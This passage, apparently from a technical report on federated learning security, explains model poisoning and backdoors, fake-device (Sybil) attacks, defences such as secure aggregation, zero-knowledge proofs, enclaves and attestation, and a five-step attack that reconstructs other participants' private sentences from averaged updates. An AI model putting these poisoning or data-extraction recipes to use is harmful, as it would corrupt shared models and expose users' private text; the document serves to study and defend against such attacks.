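Detectors are unlikely to reject honest devices at random. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 phones in a round belong to people who type in Welsh and the rest to people who type in English. A detector that flags the 5% most unusual updates may flag exactly those 50. The model would then never learn any Welsh, even though the detector's false-alarm rate is only 5%.

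An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. If excluding the Welsh phones lowers the model's accuracy for their owners from 60% to 20%, average accuracy over all users falls by only two points. Similarly, a clinic that specialises in a rare disease will send updates unlike those of a general hospital, and rejecting them removes the cases the model had most to learn from. Robust aggregation, such as a median, can have the same effect without flagging anyone.

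There is little direct evidence of which devices or classes lose accuracy under a defence, because FLPoison and the PCDM tests both report accuracy only for all the test data together. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with single-step training, Krum cut the average success of data poisoning from 62.0% to 9.4%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, from 55.0% with plain averaging to 44.6%. This loss probably falls most heavily on classes that few devices hold.

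A trusted reference can introduce its own bias. When Mouri and colleagues made the server's clean dataset for FLTrust less representative of the devices' shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

Edge-case backdoors make it hard to block attacks without rejecting honest devices, because they use the same rare inputs that make some honest people look suspicious. The server can either accept unusual updates, including these backdoors, or reject them and exclude honest users with uncommon data too. Hongyi Wang and colleagues, who introduced edge-case backdoors in 2020, warned that defending against them could be unfair to those users. Momentum doesn't solve the problem, because it makes both persistent attackers and honest users with consistently unusual data, such as someone who always types in Welsh, easier to distinguish from the majority.

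The server could compare Welsh phones only with other Welsh phones. This would stop it from treating the language itself as an anomaly, provided it could identify the groups without seeing anyone's data. But small groups are easier to take over. An attacker would need 501 of the 1,000 phones for a majority in the whole round, but only 26 of the 50 Welsh phones for a majority in that group.

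## Can a server check updates it is not allowed to see?

A server can partly check updates it is not allowed to see. A device can prove that the length of its hidden update is within a set limit, and two or more servers can jointly run a detector such as Krum without any of them seeing an update. Such checks are slower than inspecting updates directly, and many require trusting someone besides the server. Operators accept these drawbacks because an update can reveal the private data behind it.

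### Reading private sentences from an update

A language model stores a row of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) that it can read. In models that use separate rows for reading and predicting, training changes a token's reading row only if that token occurs in the training text, so anyone who sees that the row for "biopsy" has changed can infer that the text mentioned a biopsy.

*TIGER* (2026) describes how researchers first reconstructed pictures from updates and then extended the method to text. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) recovered text even when fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model. *SOMP* (2026) attacked updates that combine several texts.

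Antipov (2026), in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts read without access to the originals"), reported a stronger result on the Russian news site SecurityLab on 19 November 2026. The figure comes from *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026). The attacker there is an ordinary participant who never sees anyone else's update and works as follows:

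1. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round, which gives the average update, and subtracts its own contribution.
2. The changed rows show which tokens the other devices' texts contain.
3. A search program assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, favouring those that are fluent and fit the update.
4. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the update it would have caused, and keeps the candidate only if the average contains that pattern at a consistent strength.
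5. The attacker subtracts the patterns of the confirmed sentences, which makes fainter ones easier to find, and repeats the search.

In one test, four devices trained a 160-million-parameter model, each on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49. The 80.2% in the news report is the best result for averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). Earlier methods, including SOMP, recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests.

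The attack gets weaker as more text goes into the average. It recovered 41% to 43% of the sentences when 512 short ones were averaged, and almost none with the largest amounts of text. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones would probably contain too much text for the attack to work, so the risk is greater for a few hospitals or law firms that train a model together. In Shrikanth and colleagues' test with longer emails, only 80% of the recovered sentences were correct at 64 tokens and 67% at 96, although they say that every sentence they recovered was correct.

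Adding random noise to the shared update stopped the attack at every noise level tested, a result Antipov's article doesn't mention. Shortening long updates had no effect. However, this attack depends on close numerical matches, so another attack might tolerate more noise. *TIGER* warns that people may underestimate the risk because existing attacks fail.

### Three devices and their masks

Bonawitz and colleagues introduced secure aggregation for federated learning in 2017. To hide everything except the sum of the updates, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

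Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. All arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 99 and wraps around, so 101 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 99. A and B share the mask 62, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88.

| Device | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +62 +17 | 82 |
| B | 5 | −62 +88 | 31 |
| C | 4 | −17 −88 | 99 |

The server adds 82, 31 and 99 and gets 212, which becomes 12 on the circle. This is the correct total because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about A's update from the 82 that device A sent, since the masks could have turned any update into 82.

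For a real model, each pair of devices agrees on one short secret and uses it to generate a mask for every parameter. If C loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 13 from A and B instead of 8. The devices therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that if enough devices remain connected, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

Secure aggregation would not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because the attack uses only the average. Secure aggregation protects a device well only if the total covers many devices or contains noise.

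### One bad update in a large total

A server that sees only the total of the updates can't distinguish 3, 5 and 4 from 30, −9 and −9, because both sets add up to 12. In a round with many devices, it may not detect an attack at all.

Suppose 1,000 devices take part, and honest updates average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If one malicious device sends −10, a server that sees individual updates will easily find it, because it is about ten standard deviations below the average. The total of 1,000 honest updates is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The malicious update lowers the expected total to about 90, but the total also falls below 90 in almost four in ten rounds in which every device is honest.

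An update of −1,000 would lower the total to about −900, and the server could tell that something was wrong. It still couldn't identify the device responsible, so it could only discard the whole round. An attacker with one device in every round could then stop training altogether.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each device proves that its update is within a length limit. The device sends its masked update, a cryptographic commitment to the real update and a zero-knowledge proof that the sum of the real update's squared values is at most the square of the limit. The server can check that the proof, the commitment and the masked update are all for the same update, so a device can't prove something about one update and send another.

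The device also has to prove that each number in its update is small. On the circle of 100 numbers, 10² is 100, which counts as 0, so an update of 10 would otherwise seem to have a length of 0.

These proofs need no second server, but RoFL has to abandon the whole sum when it detects a malicious device, according to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025). EIFFeL (Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) can check properties other than length. Each device splits its update among all the others, which check it together. The work per device grows with the square of the number of devices, which Ma and colleagues consider infeasible for phones.

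ACORN-robust, a 2023 design by James Bell and colleagues, finds and removes cheating devices but needs 9 to 13 message exchanges for 500 to 2,000 devices, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. *Armadillo* needs three exchanges, because a committee of about 500 devices helps the server remove the masks from the valid updates. In simulations with 1,000 devices, *Armadillo* took 37 to 55 seconds per sum, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

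*Armadillo* assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn what individual updates contain, and that only a small share of devices are malicious (5% in its main parameters). It is also limited by model size, and Ma and colleagues intend it for small models. With about 1,000 parameters, a device needed 1.1 seconds of computation on a recent Apple laptop chip and sent 166 kilobytes. With about 16,000 parameters, it needed 15 seconds and sent 660 kilobytes. If computation and upload size kept growing at this rate, a keyboard model with ten million parameters would need two and a half hours of computation per device and an upload of more than 300 megabytes in every round.

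### Why a valid proof does not make the records honest

Suppose a simple one-parameter classifier gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat. With a step size of 1, training on the correct label changes the parameter by 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, while training on the false label "dog" changes it by 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Both updates pass a check that limits their size to 1.

Lowering the limit to 0.5 would shorten the false update, but also some of the most useful honest ones. If the model gives an unusual cat only a 10% probability of being a cat, training on the correct label changes the parameter by +0.9. A length proof doesn't reveal an update's direction, so the server can't use it to distinguish this correction from the update produced by the false label.

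Lycklama and colleagues found the same difficulty when they attacked image classifiers. In one test, a single malicious device planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for handwritten digits and by 100 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Limiting the length of updates to 4 for digits and 5 for photographs stopped this attack. A malicious device that took part in every round was harder to stop, but limits of 1 for digits and 5 for photographs prevented it from planting backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, and hardly reduced normal accuracy.

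The limits were much less effective against edge-case backdoors, which used 7s written in the European style and Southwest Airlines aeroplanes. Lycklama and colleagues say this is partly because a model has to learn from rare examples to work well.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists other properties that devices can prove, including valid formatting and the correct execution of a training step. A proof of correct training would catch a device that made up its update, but not one that trained correctly on images of dogs labelled as cats, because the proof doesn't check whether the labels are true.

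### Splitting updates between two servers

To catch a short update that points in a harmful direction, the server has to compare it with others. Most rules for doing this take a lot of computation when the numbers are hidden. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that sorting and comparing are slow because the calculation has to take the same steps whatever the values are, or the steps would reveal something about them. Their system avoids the problem by letting the server see every update. Outsiders see neither the updates nor which devices the server rejected, so attackers get less feedback about how close they came to the rejection threshold.

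With two servers, a device can split its update into two random-looking parts. On the circle of 100 numbers, it might split 5 into 62 and 43 and send one part to each server. Neither part alone reveals anything about the update. To add two hidden updates, each server adds the parts it holds. Multiplying hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a detector that measures distances needs one multiplication per parameter for every pair of devices.

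Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, reduced this overhead by compressing the updates first. Both servers generate the same random table of +1s and −1s and use it to add and subtract the parameters in thousands of different combinations. They can do this without exchanging messages because they don't have to multiply hidden numbers together. With 32 devices, this compresses each update from 11 million parameters to 2,332 numbers and preserves the squared distances between updates to within about 10%. The servers run the detector on these numbers and then add up the accepted updates at full size.

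Zhang and colleagues measured the following server time and traffic for FLAME, the clustering defence described earlier, with a model of 11 million parameters:

| Devices | Time without compression | Time with compression | Traffic without compression | Traffic with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 minutes | 25 seconds | 1,175 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 16 | 65 minutes | 57 seconds | 4,435 GB | 0.9 GB |
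| 32 | 4.1 hours | 2.2 minutes | 17,217 GB | 3.7 GB |

The compressed version took 16 minutes to run one round with 128 devices, while the uncompressed version exceeded the time limit. Even with compression, the time grows roughly with the square of the number of devices once there are many, so a round with 6,500 phones would take far too long.

Compression makes the distances slightly wrong, so the servers can occasionally accept a malicious update. They therefore shorten any accepted update that is longer than the median, so that it matches the shortest update in the round. Zhang and colleagues report that the compressed detectors resisted attacks almost as well as the originals. But compressed detectors can't be expected to outperform the originals, and XFED, the attack without coordination described earlier, defeated FLAME when the server could see every update.

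*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses two or more servers and keeps the updates private unless all the servers collude. Each device encrypts its update, then multiplies the encrypted update by a secret random number that all devices share. The servers calculate on the encrypted updates and decrypt only the results, which are still multiplied by the secret number. If three devices have suspicion scores of 2, 3 and 50 and the secret number is 7, the servers see 14, 21 and 350. They can identify the outlier without learning the actual scores, although they learn the ratios between them.

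Kasyap and colleagues ran Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust this way. They report that *PRoVeFL* was up to ten times faster than ELSA, an earlier two-server system that checks only length, and up to 100 times faster than the older system Prio. It can also prove to the devices that the servers applied the rule correctly, as long as one server is honest.

All of this depends on finding servers that won't collude. Ma and colleagues doubt that a company can credibly separate two servers it runs, and point out that bringing in an outside operator adds engineering work and risk. A group of hospitals could ask two of its members to run a server each, which seems more realistic than a phone company giving half of every update to a competitor.

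### Comparing the sums of small groups

The server can also divide the devices into random groups and use secure aggregation within each group. It then sees only one sum per group and can compare these sums as if they were individual updates. This requires no extra server. Smaller groups make an attacker easier to locate, but they also reveal more about the other devices.

Suppose again that honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 and a malicious one lies ten standard deviations from their average. In a group of g devices, the malicious update moves the group's average by 10/g. Averages of g honest updates have a standard deviation of 1/√g, so the group's average lies 10/√g standard deviations from that of an honest group.

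| Devices per group | Standard deviations by which the attacker's group stands out | Groups with a malicious device, if 1% of devices are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 4 | 5 | 4% |
| 25 | 2 | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |

With groups of four, the server could find nearly all the affected groups and would discard about 4% of the updates. With groups of 25, it would miss many affected groups, and discarding all of them would throw out 22% of the updates, nearly all honest.

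But a sum over four devices offers little privacy. When four devices trained on eight very short sentences each, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 91% to 100% of the sentences in about a minute on one graphics processor. The server would hold the same information about each group. If three devices in a group of four were working with the server, they could also subtract their own updates from the sum to reveal the fourth device's update.

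*FedGT* (2023) identifies individual devices by putting each one into several overlapping groups. For example, nine devices could form a three-by-three grid, with each row and column as a group. If one device is malicious, its row and column both look suspicious, and the device is where they cross. Two malicious devices in different rows and columns make two rows and two columns suspicious. These cross at four places, so the server would exclude two honest devices as well.

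More overlapping groups would resolve such cases, but every additional sum reveals more about the individual updates. Once the server has nine independent sums over nine devices, it can solve for each device's update. Each device also has to upload a separately masked update for each of its groups. With ten million parameters at four bytes each, a device in two groups uploads at least 80 megabytes instead of 40.

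Sums from different rounds can also reveal a single device's update. If the updates from devices A, B and C total 12 in one round and those from A and B total 8 in the next, C's update was probably about 4. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server learned about individual devices this way. That work recommended choosing each round's participants so that such subtractions don't work. Fresh random groups in every round give the server more combinations to compare. *DSFL* (2025) combines group sums with a second server.

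### Running the check in sealed hardware

Any detector could run at close to ordinary speed in a trusted execution environment (or enclave), the protected server hardware that Google's new system uses, because inside it the data is not hidden. The hardware also produces evidence of which program is running. Daly and colleagues build on this as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program and a fingerprint of the software that runs it in a public log.
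2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its records and attaches a policy that names the permitted programs.
3. A key service, which itself runs in enclaves, releases the decryption key only to an enclave that runs one of those programs.
4. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result. The keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days.

Such a program could look for false labels, cap the number of records per phone, or compare phones with one another. Users would have to trust the chip makers, here AMD and Intel, and trust that someone competent reads the published code. They would also have to accept the hardware's known weaknesses, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge. These include side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that reveal something about the data inside. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) is about this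 problem.

Attackers can also read a published detector and test their records against it before uploading them. The operator could keep the threshold secret, since programs can load unpublished settings while running. Naming suspicious phones would be harder, because the program is allowed to release only results that don't expose individuals. A detector that compares phones also complicates the privacy guarantee, since one person's data could then affect whether the program uses someone else's.

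The measured overhead is far lower than for the cryptographic methods. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese keyboard model in about six days and used all of them. Its older system had reached fewer than half as many phones in 38 days. Training ran on as few as 14 machines. An English model took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, it served users about as well as its predecessor. The largest model trained this way so far has ten million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need enclaves with graphics processors.

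### What companies say they use

Google's older system combined secure aggregation with noise, according to Daly and colleagues. Their September 2026 paper reports that the enclave system is now in production for Gboard. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system, also in production, that computes usage statistics in enclaves.

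In 2022, Meta described a different arrangement, Papaya, in which phones compute updates and enclaves on the server combine them. The newer enclave systems from Apple (2024) and Meta (2025) run trained models for phone users and don't train on their data.

These designs mainly protect users from the operator. Daly and colleagues describe no check for poisoned records, but one of their privacy measures should help. Google's models meet a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much any one phone can influence the result. Training methods usually meet this standard by capping each phone's contribution and adding noise, both of which also weaken many backdoors. The protection shrinks as the number of malicious phones grows.

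If Google compares data from different phones inside the enclave to find poisoned records, the code should appear in the public log, where outsiders could look for it. A filter that examines each phone's data separately could remain secret, because the system allows private code for that purpose.

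## Why is it hard to choose honest devices from a large population?

A server cannot tell in advance which devices are honest, so most systems choose devices at random. But one attacker can register many times, and each registration is as likely to be chosen as a real person's phone.

Suppose 90,000 people use an app and an attacker registers 10,000 fake devices. The fakes make up 10% of the population, so a round of 50 contains five of them on average. In general, with N genuine devices, an attacker who wants a share q of the population needs

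$$F = \frac{q}{1-q}\,N$$

fake ones. One fake device for every nine genuine ones gives a share of 10%, and equal numbers give 50%.

Fake devices can make up a much larger share of a round than of the population, because real phones are often ineligible. In *FLINT*, Wang, Kannan and colleagues (2023) found that 70% of devices using one of LinkedIn's mobile apps were on wi-fi, 34% had a battery charge of at least 80%, and 93% ran an operating system from September 2019 or later. Only 22% met all three conditions, but a fake device can always claim to meet them. If a population had 90,000 real phones and 10,000 fake ones, and 22% of the real phones were eligible, the server would choose from 19,800 real phones and all 10,000 fakes. The fakes would be 10% of the population but about a third of each round.

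### Why one attacker can pass as many

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that strangers on a large network cannot reliably rule this out without a trusted authority. Without one, they can only test each newcomer directly or rely on what other participants say about it.

In a direct test, each newcomer must do something that one computer could not do for several identities at once, such as solve a puzzle within a second. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest phone the system accepts, so an attacker whose computer is 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that second and pass as 1,000 phones. The server would also have to test every identity at the same moment, or the attacker could reuse the same computer for each test. That isn't possible when phones come online at different hours.

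Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

Douceur concluded that a large system needs a trusted authority to certify identities. Federated learning has a central server, but it can act as this authority only if it can verify which devices are separate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for doing this, and that in practice somebody has to check identities manually or in person. Such checks are easy for a group of 20 hospitals but not for an app with a hundred million users.

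Phone systems instead rely on manufacturers, which build secret keys into their hardware. A server that accepts only phones with such a key treats the manufacturer as the authority. Douceur recognised hardware keys as a form of certification, but warned that a system that depends on an outside mechanism can become insecure when somebody changes that mechanism for unrelated reasons.

### What an attacker can do with fake phones

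An emulator is a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer, and one computer can run several at once. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) presents an attack designed for such fake phones. The fakes have no real data and no information about the other devices, but they receive the shared model whenever the server selects them.

The attacker first picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters. In round t, each selected fake device sends

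$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and λ is a large number, one million by default. If a model's only parameter is at 2.2 and the useless model has it at 0, every fake device sends −2.2 million. The attacker always pulls towards the same useless model, so the effects of different rounds add up. Random noise would push the model in a different direction each time and largely cancel out.

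Cao and Gong tested this attack with 1,000 genuine devices. Under plain averaging, ten fakes were enough to reduce the model to guessing. Accuracy fell less under the trimmed mean, although the server in this test knew exactly how many fakes were in each round. With 100 fakes, the attack lowered accuracy on shopping records by 32%, while random noise and another simple attack lowered it by at most 4%. With 250 fakes, the attack lowered it by 49%. The fakes made up 9% and 20% of all devices in these two cases, but Cao and Gong report 10% and 25% because they divide the number of fakes by the number of genuine devices.

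Under the trimmed mean, the attack worked about equally well whether the server sampled 1% of the devices or all of them. Combining trimming with a limit on the length of updates didn't stop the attack either. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or a limit.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) tests an attacker who controls fake devices and also takes over a few real ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the compromised devices' pictures and gives the generated pictures to the fake devices. These pictures help the attacker estimate what honest updates look like, and so how far a malicious update can deviate before the server's rule blocks it.

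The cost comparison is based on the assumptions that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that one in a hundred of these devices runs the target app. An attacker who wants 100 devices with the app therefore has to buy 10,000. A device without the app can serve as a fake, so each fake costs $1. The table gives the model's highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine devices, 25 of them drawn per round.

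| Real devices taken over | Norm bounding, 10% malicious: cost | Norm bounding, 10% malicious: accuracy | Median, 20% malicious: cost | Median, 20% malicious: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all fake | $112 | 52.5% | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1, the rest fake | $111 | 49.5% | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3, the rest fake | $300 | 46.2% | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5, the rest fake | $500 | 44.8% | $500 | 11.5% |
| All | $10,000 | 41.7% | $20,000 | 10.6% |

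In a similar setup without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy of 86.6% with norm bounding and 84.2% with the median, compared with 10% for guessing. Against the median, taking over a single real device made the attack almost as damaging as taking over 200, even though that device had no pictures for three of the ten classes. The prices of real and fake devices are assumptions, but their ratio matters more than their level. If most malicious devices can be fake, an attack costs a small fraction of what it would cost with real ones.

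### What a phone can prove about itself

A server can keep out emulators by requiring attestation, which is evidence from a device's hardware or operating system that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. On Android, an app can obtain it through Google's Play Integrity service. The process works roughly like this:

1. The app asks for a verdict and includes a fingerprint of the request it wants to protect, so that nobody can reuse the verdict for a different request.
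2. The phone's protected hardware signs a statement about the software that the phone started up with.
3. Google checks the evidence and issues a verdict on the phone and the app.
4. The app forwards the verdict to its own server, which decides whether to accept the phone.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels for phones, in force since May 2025:

| Verdict | What it indicates |
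|---|---|
| Basic | The check ran on a physical Android device, but its operating system may be modified, and it may be passing on requests for an emulator |
| Device | The device is a certified model and started up with the manufacturer's own operating system |
| Strong | The same, and the device has had security updates within the last year |

Companies that train on phones have used attestation for years. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) explains that Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so its server could not ask users to log in. Google instead used Android's attestation to keep out devices that weren't genuine. Apple's system also admits only genuine devices, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021). *Project Florida* (2023), a platform that other developers can build on, requires an attestation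 certificate from each device before it joins and supports Google's and Huawei's attestation services.

Attestation ties each identity to a piece of hardware, so an attacker who wants 10,000 identities has to obtain many real phones instead of running emulators on a few computers. It doesn't prove that a phone has only one owner-controlled identity or that its owner is honest.

### What attestation leaves out

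Attestation verifies the phone and its software, but not whether its records are true. If someone types false sentences into a genuine phone, the unmodified app will train on them correctly and the phone will pass every check. Bonawitz and colleagues expected attestation to give "some protection" against compromised devices, but they left open the threat of "content farms", where people use large numbers of unmodified phones to steer a model.

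Verifying that a device is registered does not show that its data is accurate. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), an authority signs each sensor's key, and the sensor proves that it holds a signed key without revealing which one. This lets the system verify that the data came from a registered sensor, but a registered thermometer next to a radiator will still report a misleading temperature with a valid signature.

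Attestation on phones also has a gap, because current platforms measure an app's code when it loads but not while it runs (*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, 2026). An attacker who alters the program in memory after it loads may therefore go undetected. Intel's OpenFL, which is meant for organisations, goes further. According to Daly and colleagues, it can run training inside protected hardware on each participant's computer, and the server can confirm which code ran there before it accepts the update. This prevents a participant from making up an update.

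Attackers can also use a real phone to get valid verdicts and then pass them to emulators. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes this as common among people who automate abuse at scale. The API can show how many verdicts an app requested on a phone within the last hour. A phone that serves hundreds of emulators would stand out, but one that serves three would be harder to notice.

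Google also offers device recall, still in beta, which stores three yes-or-no values for a phone. These values remain if the user resets the phone or reinstalls the app. A server could use one of them to mark a phone it has caught before, without learning who owns it. Three values are far too few for defences such as FoolsGold, which need a record of each device's past updates.

### What it costs to control many real phones

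If attestation keeps out fake devices, an attacker needs real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that getting enough of them would cost too much. At their estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone, 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations would cost $2.5 million, and the 25% that some experiments assume would cost more than $6 billion.

To manipulate updates, an attacker also has to break into each phone's operating system and avoid malware scanners. Google changes its training tasks often, so the attacker would need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working. Renting hijacked phones or compromising a popular app could be cheaper than buying phones, but the attacker would still have to stay hidden. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone who controlled so many phones could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker could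 reach a large share of phones, but would probably control the server as well.

This argument is weaker for data poisoning, because the attacker has no malicious software to hide or maintain and the phone passes attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept this, so they set their limit for data poisoning ten times as high as their limit for model poisoning. A spammer whose messages end up in other people's training data doesn't need to own the phones.

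The attacker's cost also depends on the size of the population. In the example of an app with 90,000 users, an attacker would need 10,000 phones to make up 10% of the population, which would cost $250,000 at $25 each. If the company trains a separate model for 1,000 people who use the app in a less widely spoken language, an attacker could reach 10% of that population with 111 phones, for less than $3,000.

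Cao and Gong reject the argument that cost limits attackers, because emulated phones are cheap. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that operators already keep emulated phones out. Mozaffari and colleagues consider fake devices unrealistic for Gboard or Siri, but realistic for apps built on less secure software and for models trained on the users of a social network, where fake accounts are common. Whether fake devices are a realistic threat depends on how well a particular system checks its devices, which none of these researchers tested on a live system.

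Cao and Gong also object that a rarely selected device can still do serious damage if the server draws it near the end of training, when few honest rounds remain to repair the model. If 0.01% of devices are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, the chance that at least one malicious device takes part in the last ten rounds is about 5%. An operator who notices the damage can restore an earlier copy of the model.

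### Most devices have no record

In a large population, a server can rarely judge devices by their past behavior, because most of the devices it selects have never taken part before. If it draws 50 devices from a million in each of 500 rounds, it fills 25,000 places, so at most 2.5% of the devices ever take part. If every draw is random, only about 300 devices take part more than once. Even in the last round, on average, the server has seen only about one of the 50 devices before.

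If a server fully trusts new devices, an attacker can abandon an identity after each attack and register a new one. But nearly all devices in a large population are new to the server, so giving new devices little trust means ignoring nearly all of the population.

When the same devices return often, attackers can exploit a reputation system by behaving honestly in some rounds. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that flips labels for a while, then behaves well until its reputation recovers. A server that trusts devices that behave well in at least 80% of rounds would keep trusting one that attacks in every tenth round.

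Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, proposed removing devices permanently on the basis of a score. Each device reports its loss $L_k$, a measure of how many and how large its model's errors are, and gets the score

$$A_k = \frac{1 + L_k}{1 + \min_j L_j}$$

The system removes every device whose score is above a threshold, such as the average or median score. In a test where two of ten devices had random changes to their models, this raised accuracy on evenly spread MNIST digits from 95.1% to 98.5% after ten rounds.

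A real attacker could evade the rule by reporting a low loss. The rule would also remove honest devices, starting with those whose data the model handles worst. Suppose four honest devices report losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their scores are 1.00, 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27, with a median of 1.14, so the system permanently removes the two devices above the median. In the next round, it would remove half of those that remain.

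Limiting how often a device can return is simpler than judging its record. Google already does this for privacy reasons. Daly and colleagues report that its older system let a phone contribute to an English keyboard model once every six days, so a phone could take part at most eight times over 5,000 rounds. The newer system collects all the uploads before training starts and can spread them evenly, which lowered the maximum to three. Phones that are often available also no longer have an advantage. An attacker would get no extra turns from a single upload by keeping a phone plugged in all day, but could still get more turns by making several uploads pass as separate phones.

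### Choosing the fastest or most useful devices

Random selection can be slow, since one device with a poor connection may hold up a whole round. Researchers have therefore designed many rules for choosing better devices. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) describes several. FedCS collects information about devices' computing power and connections, then chooses as many devices as can finish before a deadline. Power-of-Choice favors devices on which the current model has a high loss, because the model can learn more from them. Oort selects devices based on both speed and usefulness.

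All of these rules can help an attacker, because they depend on what the devices report. Li and colleagues note that a dishonest device can exaggerate its abilities to get selected. Suppose the server draws 200 candidates at random and keeps the 50 that report the highest loss. If 5% of devices are malicious, about ten of the candidates will be. If all ten report an enormous loss, they will all be selected and make up 20% of the chosen devices instead of 5%.

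A device with poisoned records may not need to report a false loss to be selected. If its owner has labelled every dog as a cat, a model that recognises dogs will have a high loss on those records, so Power-of-Choice will prefer that device. Thakur and colleagues' rule would remove it because of the same high loss. Neither rule can distinguish falsely labelled records from correctly labelled but difficult ones, because both kinds produce a high loss.

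Speed is easier to check than usefulness, since the server can time each device. But an attacker who makes up an update can skip training and answer almost immediately. Preferring fast devices also favours people with expensive phones. Gouissem and colleagues warn that the devices with the most computing power may not hold data that represents the whole population.

### Entry rules that keep honest people out

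A server can make its entry rules stricter, but this also excludes honest devices. For example, when Google began to require a security update within the last year for its "strong" verdict, the number of strong verdicts on recent Android versions fell by an estimated 14.5%. Many of the phones affected were probably just old, or came from manufacturers that had stopped providing updates.

The stricter check can even increase the share of malicious phones if the attacker's phones pass it. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 phones are malicious and all of those are up to date. Excluding 14.5% of the honest phones would leave 76,950 honest ones and raise the malicious share from 10% to 11.5%.

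Wang and colleagues list other possible conditions, such as the age and reputation of a user's account and the time since the device last took part. A minimum account age would slow down an attacker who registers thousands of new accounts, but it would also exclude new users. Wang and colleagues recommend relaxing a hardware requirement if the model works worse for people with older phones.

Even ordinary conditions for taking part can bias the data. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* notes that bias in Apple's system could come from users having to opt in and from their devices having to meet the usual charging and wi-fi requirements. Someone who shares a phone or has no wi-fi at home would rarely take part. If such people write differently from other users, the model learns less about how they write, and their updates look more unusual when they arrive.

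### Letting devices check the draw

Devices may also have reason to distrust the server. Even with secure aggregation, a dishonest server could select one real phone and 49 devices of its own, then subtract its own devices' updates from the sum to reveal the phone's update. Random selection that the server can't manipulate makes this much harder.

Zhifeng Jiang and colleagues published one solution, Lotto, in 2024. It uses a verifiable random function, which combines a device's secret key with a public value to produce a number that looks random. The device can prove that it calculated the number correctly without revealing the key. A simple lottery of this kind works as follows:

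1. Each device registers a public key that belongs to its secret key.
2. The system announces a fresh public value for the round.
3. Each device calculates its own number between 0 and 1, and takes part if the number is below a set limit.
4. The other participants check the proofs, so nobody can join without a winning number.

With a million devices and a limit of 0.00005, about 50 devices are selected, though the exact number varies. Devices must create their keys before the public value is revealed. Otherwise, an attacker could try new keys until one was selected, which would take about 20,000 attempts on average.

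In Google's newer system, outsiders can read the program that selects the uploads for each round. An example in Daly and colleagues' paper uses an ordinary random-sampling function, which runs inside protected server hardware.

These methods can show that a draw was fair but not that the participants are separate people. Each identity gets one ticket in the lottery, so an attacker with 10,000 identities gets 10,000 tickets.

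### Why spot checks need the data

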